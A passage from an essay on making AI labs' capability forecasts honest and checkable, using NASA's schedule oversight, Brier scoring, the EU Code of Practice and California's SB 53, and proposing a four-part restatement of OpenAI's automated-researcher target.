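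NASA's promises are still not as reliable as a 70% confidence level implies. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NASA* (2025) that 23 of 53 major projects since 2009, or 43%, had gone over budget by 15% or more. If every project had a 70% chance of meeting its commitments, no more than about 30% should have gone over budget by any amount. This isn't a clean test, since some of the projects began before the policy. Three projects connected with Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, accounted for almost half of the total overrun. NASA's method seems to work least well on its largest and most novel projects, which are the ones most like building an automated AI researcher.

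NASA can't quietly replace a date it is about to miss by six months or more. By law, it must notify Congress if a project is likely to reach a major milestone that late or overrun its development budget by 15%. If costs rise by more than 30%, Congress must reauthorise the project for work to continue. GAO (2026) still reports original dates after they have been revised. For example, it notes that an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, a year after its revised date and more than three and a half years after its original one. It also reports that a space probe launched three months before its committed date with $22.2 million of its development reserves unspent.

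### Rewarding honest probabilities

A confidence level is only useful if the people who supply it are honest. Scoring them can help. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe, and the Brier score is proper. Suppose a researcher thinks a project has a 30% chance of finishing by March and reports a probability of q. Her expected score, where lower is better, is

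0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

If she honestly reports 30%, she can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 80% to please her manager raises it to 0.46, and saying 10% to seem cautious raises it to 0.25.

This works only if she can't affect the outcome. If she runs the project, she can report 0%, stop work and get a perfect score of zero. Whether that is tempting depends on what success is worth to her. Suppose finishing on time is worth V, and her employer fines her k times her Brier score. Continuing and reporting honestly is then worth

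0.3V − 0.21k

on average, while reporting 0% and giving up is worth nothing. She does better by giving up if k is more than about 1.4 times V. A lab has so much to gain from an automated researcher that no likely penalty for bad forecasting would make it stop trying. A safety goal that brings in no revenue is easier to abandon.

Changing the definition is even easier. A lab could say it is 100% sure of having a research intern by September, decide in September what counts as one, and also get a perfect score.

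The lab should therefore get its forecasts from people who neither manage the work nor decide whether it has succeeded, and score those forecasts over many projects. The forecasters may be too pessimistic at first, as the observers in the computer tutorial experiment were, but a consistent error of that kind shows up in the scores, and they can correct it.

### Rules for AI labs

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers for their models and must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainty.

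The Code asks for a forecast and lets companies express it honestly. Companies give these estimates to the EU's AI Office in their safety frameworks. But they generally have to publish only a summary of a framework, and only when that is necessary to deal with the risks, so outsiders may never see the dates. Anthropic's public forecast for automated research answers a similar question, but without a probability it would be very hard to score.

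California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals more with commitments. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days of making it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether a company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab should therefore not be penalized for missing a date it forecast honestly, but it could be fined up to $1 million for falsely reporting that it had installed a safeguard. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

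Neither law provides an independent judge of a lab's dates. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that broader outside review wasn't yet feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund replied that promising to work with such organisations would help create them. Since then, Anthropic has given METR employee-like access, and the companies in the White House accord have agreed to engage auditors.

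At NASA, independent review boards normally get a project's cost and schedule model 60 days before a major review, but NASA's inspector general found that the depth of their checks varied widely because they had no formal guidance. The inspector general also recommended software to record every change a team made to its inputs, so that reviewers could see if someone had adjusted them to get a better answer. NASA rejected that recommendation but offered to work on other ways of verifying inputs. An auditor of AI labs would need a similar record of changes to dates and definitions.

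### The risk of vaguer promises

A company that can be punished for what it writes has a reason to write less, as SpaceX's cautious filing on orbital data centres suggests. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Its more ambitious safety goals appear in the non-binding Roadmap. Anthropic may have separated the two just to keep the legal document simple, but doing so also limits what a regulator could hold it to.

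If people know that a company is promising nothing, they can make other plans, so making fewer promises isn't always a loss. A vague phrase like "moving towards" is worse, because it encourages people to rely on the company without giving them anything to check.

A law can discourage vague forecasts by specifying what they must include. NASA has good reason to be vague with Congress, which can refuse to continue a project that goes far over budget. But the law requires NASA to give a baseline cost and date for each major project. A regulator could similarly ask each lab for the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a capability threshold. If the regulator asked only for a forecast, a lab could comply by answering "between 2027 and 2045".

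Forecasts and promises should also carry different penalties. If a lab is liable whenever a forecast fails, it will add years to its dates, and people preparing for dangerous capabilities will start too late. It makes more sense to penalise a lab for publishing a forecast that its own records contradict, or for breaking a promise about something it controls, such as giving an auditor access.

### One date in four parts

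OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 could be split into four statements. OpenAI hasn't published probabilities for it, so the ones below extend the earlier illustration. The test below is also only an example.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Target | We are organising our research to have an automated AI researcher by 31 March 2028. |
| Probability | We see a 10% chance of success by June 2027, 30% by March 2028, 50% by December 2028 and 90% by June 2031. We will update these figures every six months and keep the old ones online. |
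| Definition of success | The system receives 20 unpublished machine-learning problems that research teams have recently solved in about three months each. It solves at least 10 of them. People may stop it for safety reasons but may not help it. |
| Outside judge | An independent evaluator chooses the problems, keeps them secret until the test, and publishes the result by 30 June 2028, whatever it is. |

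The target can stay at March 2028 as long as it helps OpenAI organise its work. Staff can see from the probabilities that the company regards the target as a stretch, and a supplier deciding whether to build a factory can use the later dates.

The definition rules out help, whereas OpenAI's phrase "under human supervision" leaves open whether help is allowed. Because people have already solved the problems, the evaluator can compare the system with humans without paying for new research. With only twenty problems, though, a system that can solve just 40% of such problems would still pass about a quarter of the time, so the evaluator should publish the number solved as well as the pass-or-fail result.

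If the system fails, OpenAI will have missed its target, but that won't make its forecast unreasonable, because OpenAI gave failure a 70% chance. It also won't have broken a promise, because the four statements don't include a promise to build an automated researcher. The promises are to publish updates and let someone else run the test, both of which OpenAI can control.

The 10% date matters most for safety. If OpenAI published similar probabilities for the safeguards an automated researcher would need, outsiders could compare the early end of the researcher forecast with the late end of the safeguards forecast. With a 10% chance of having the researcher by June 2027, OpenAI would need to be about 90% sure of having the safeguards by then.
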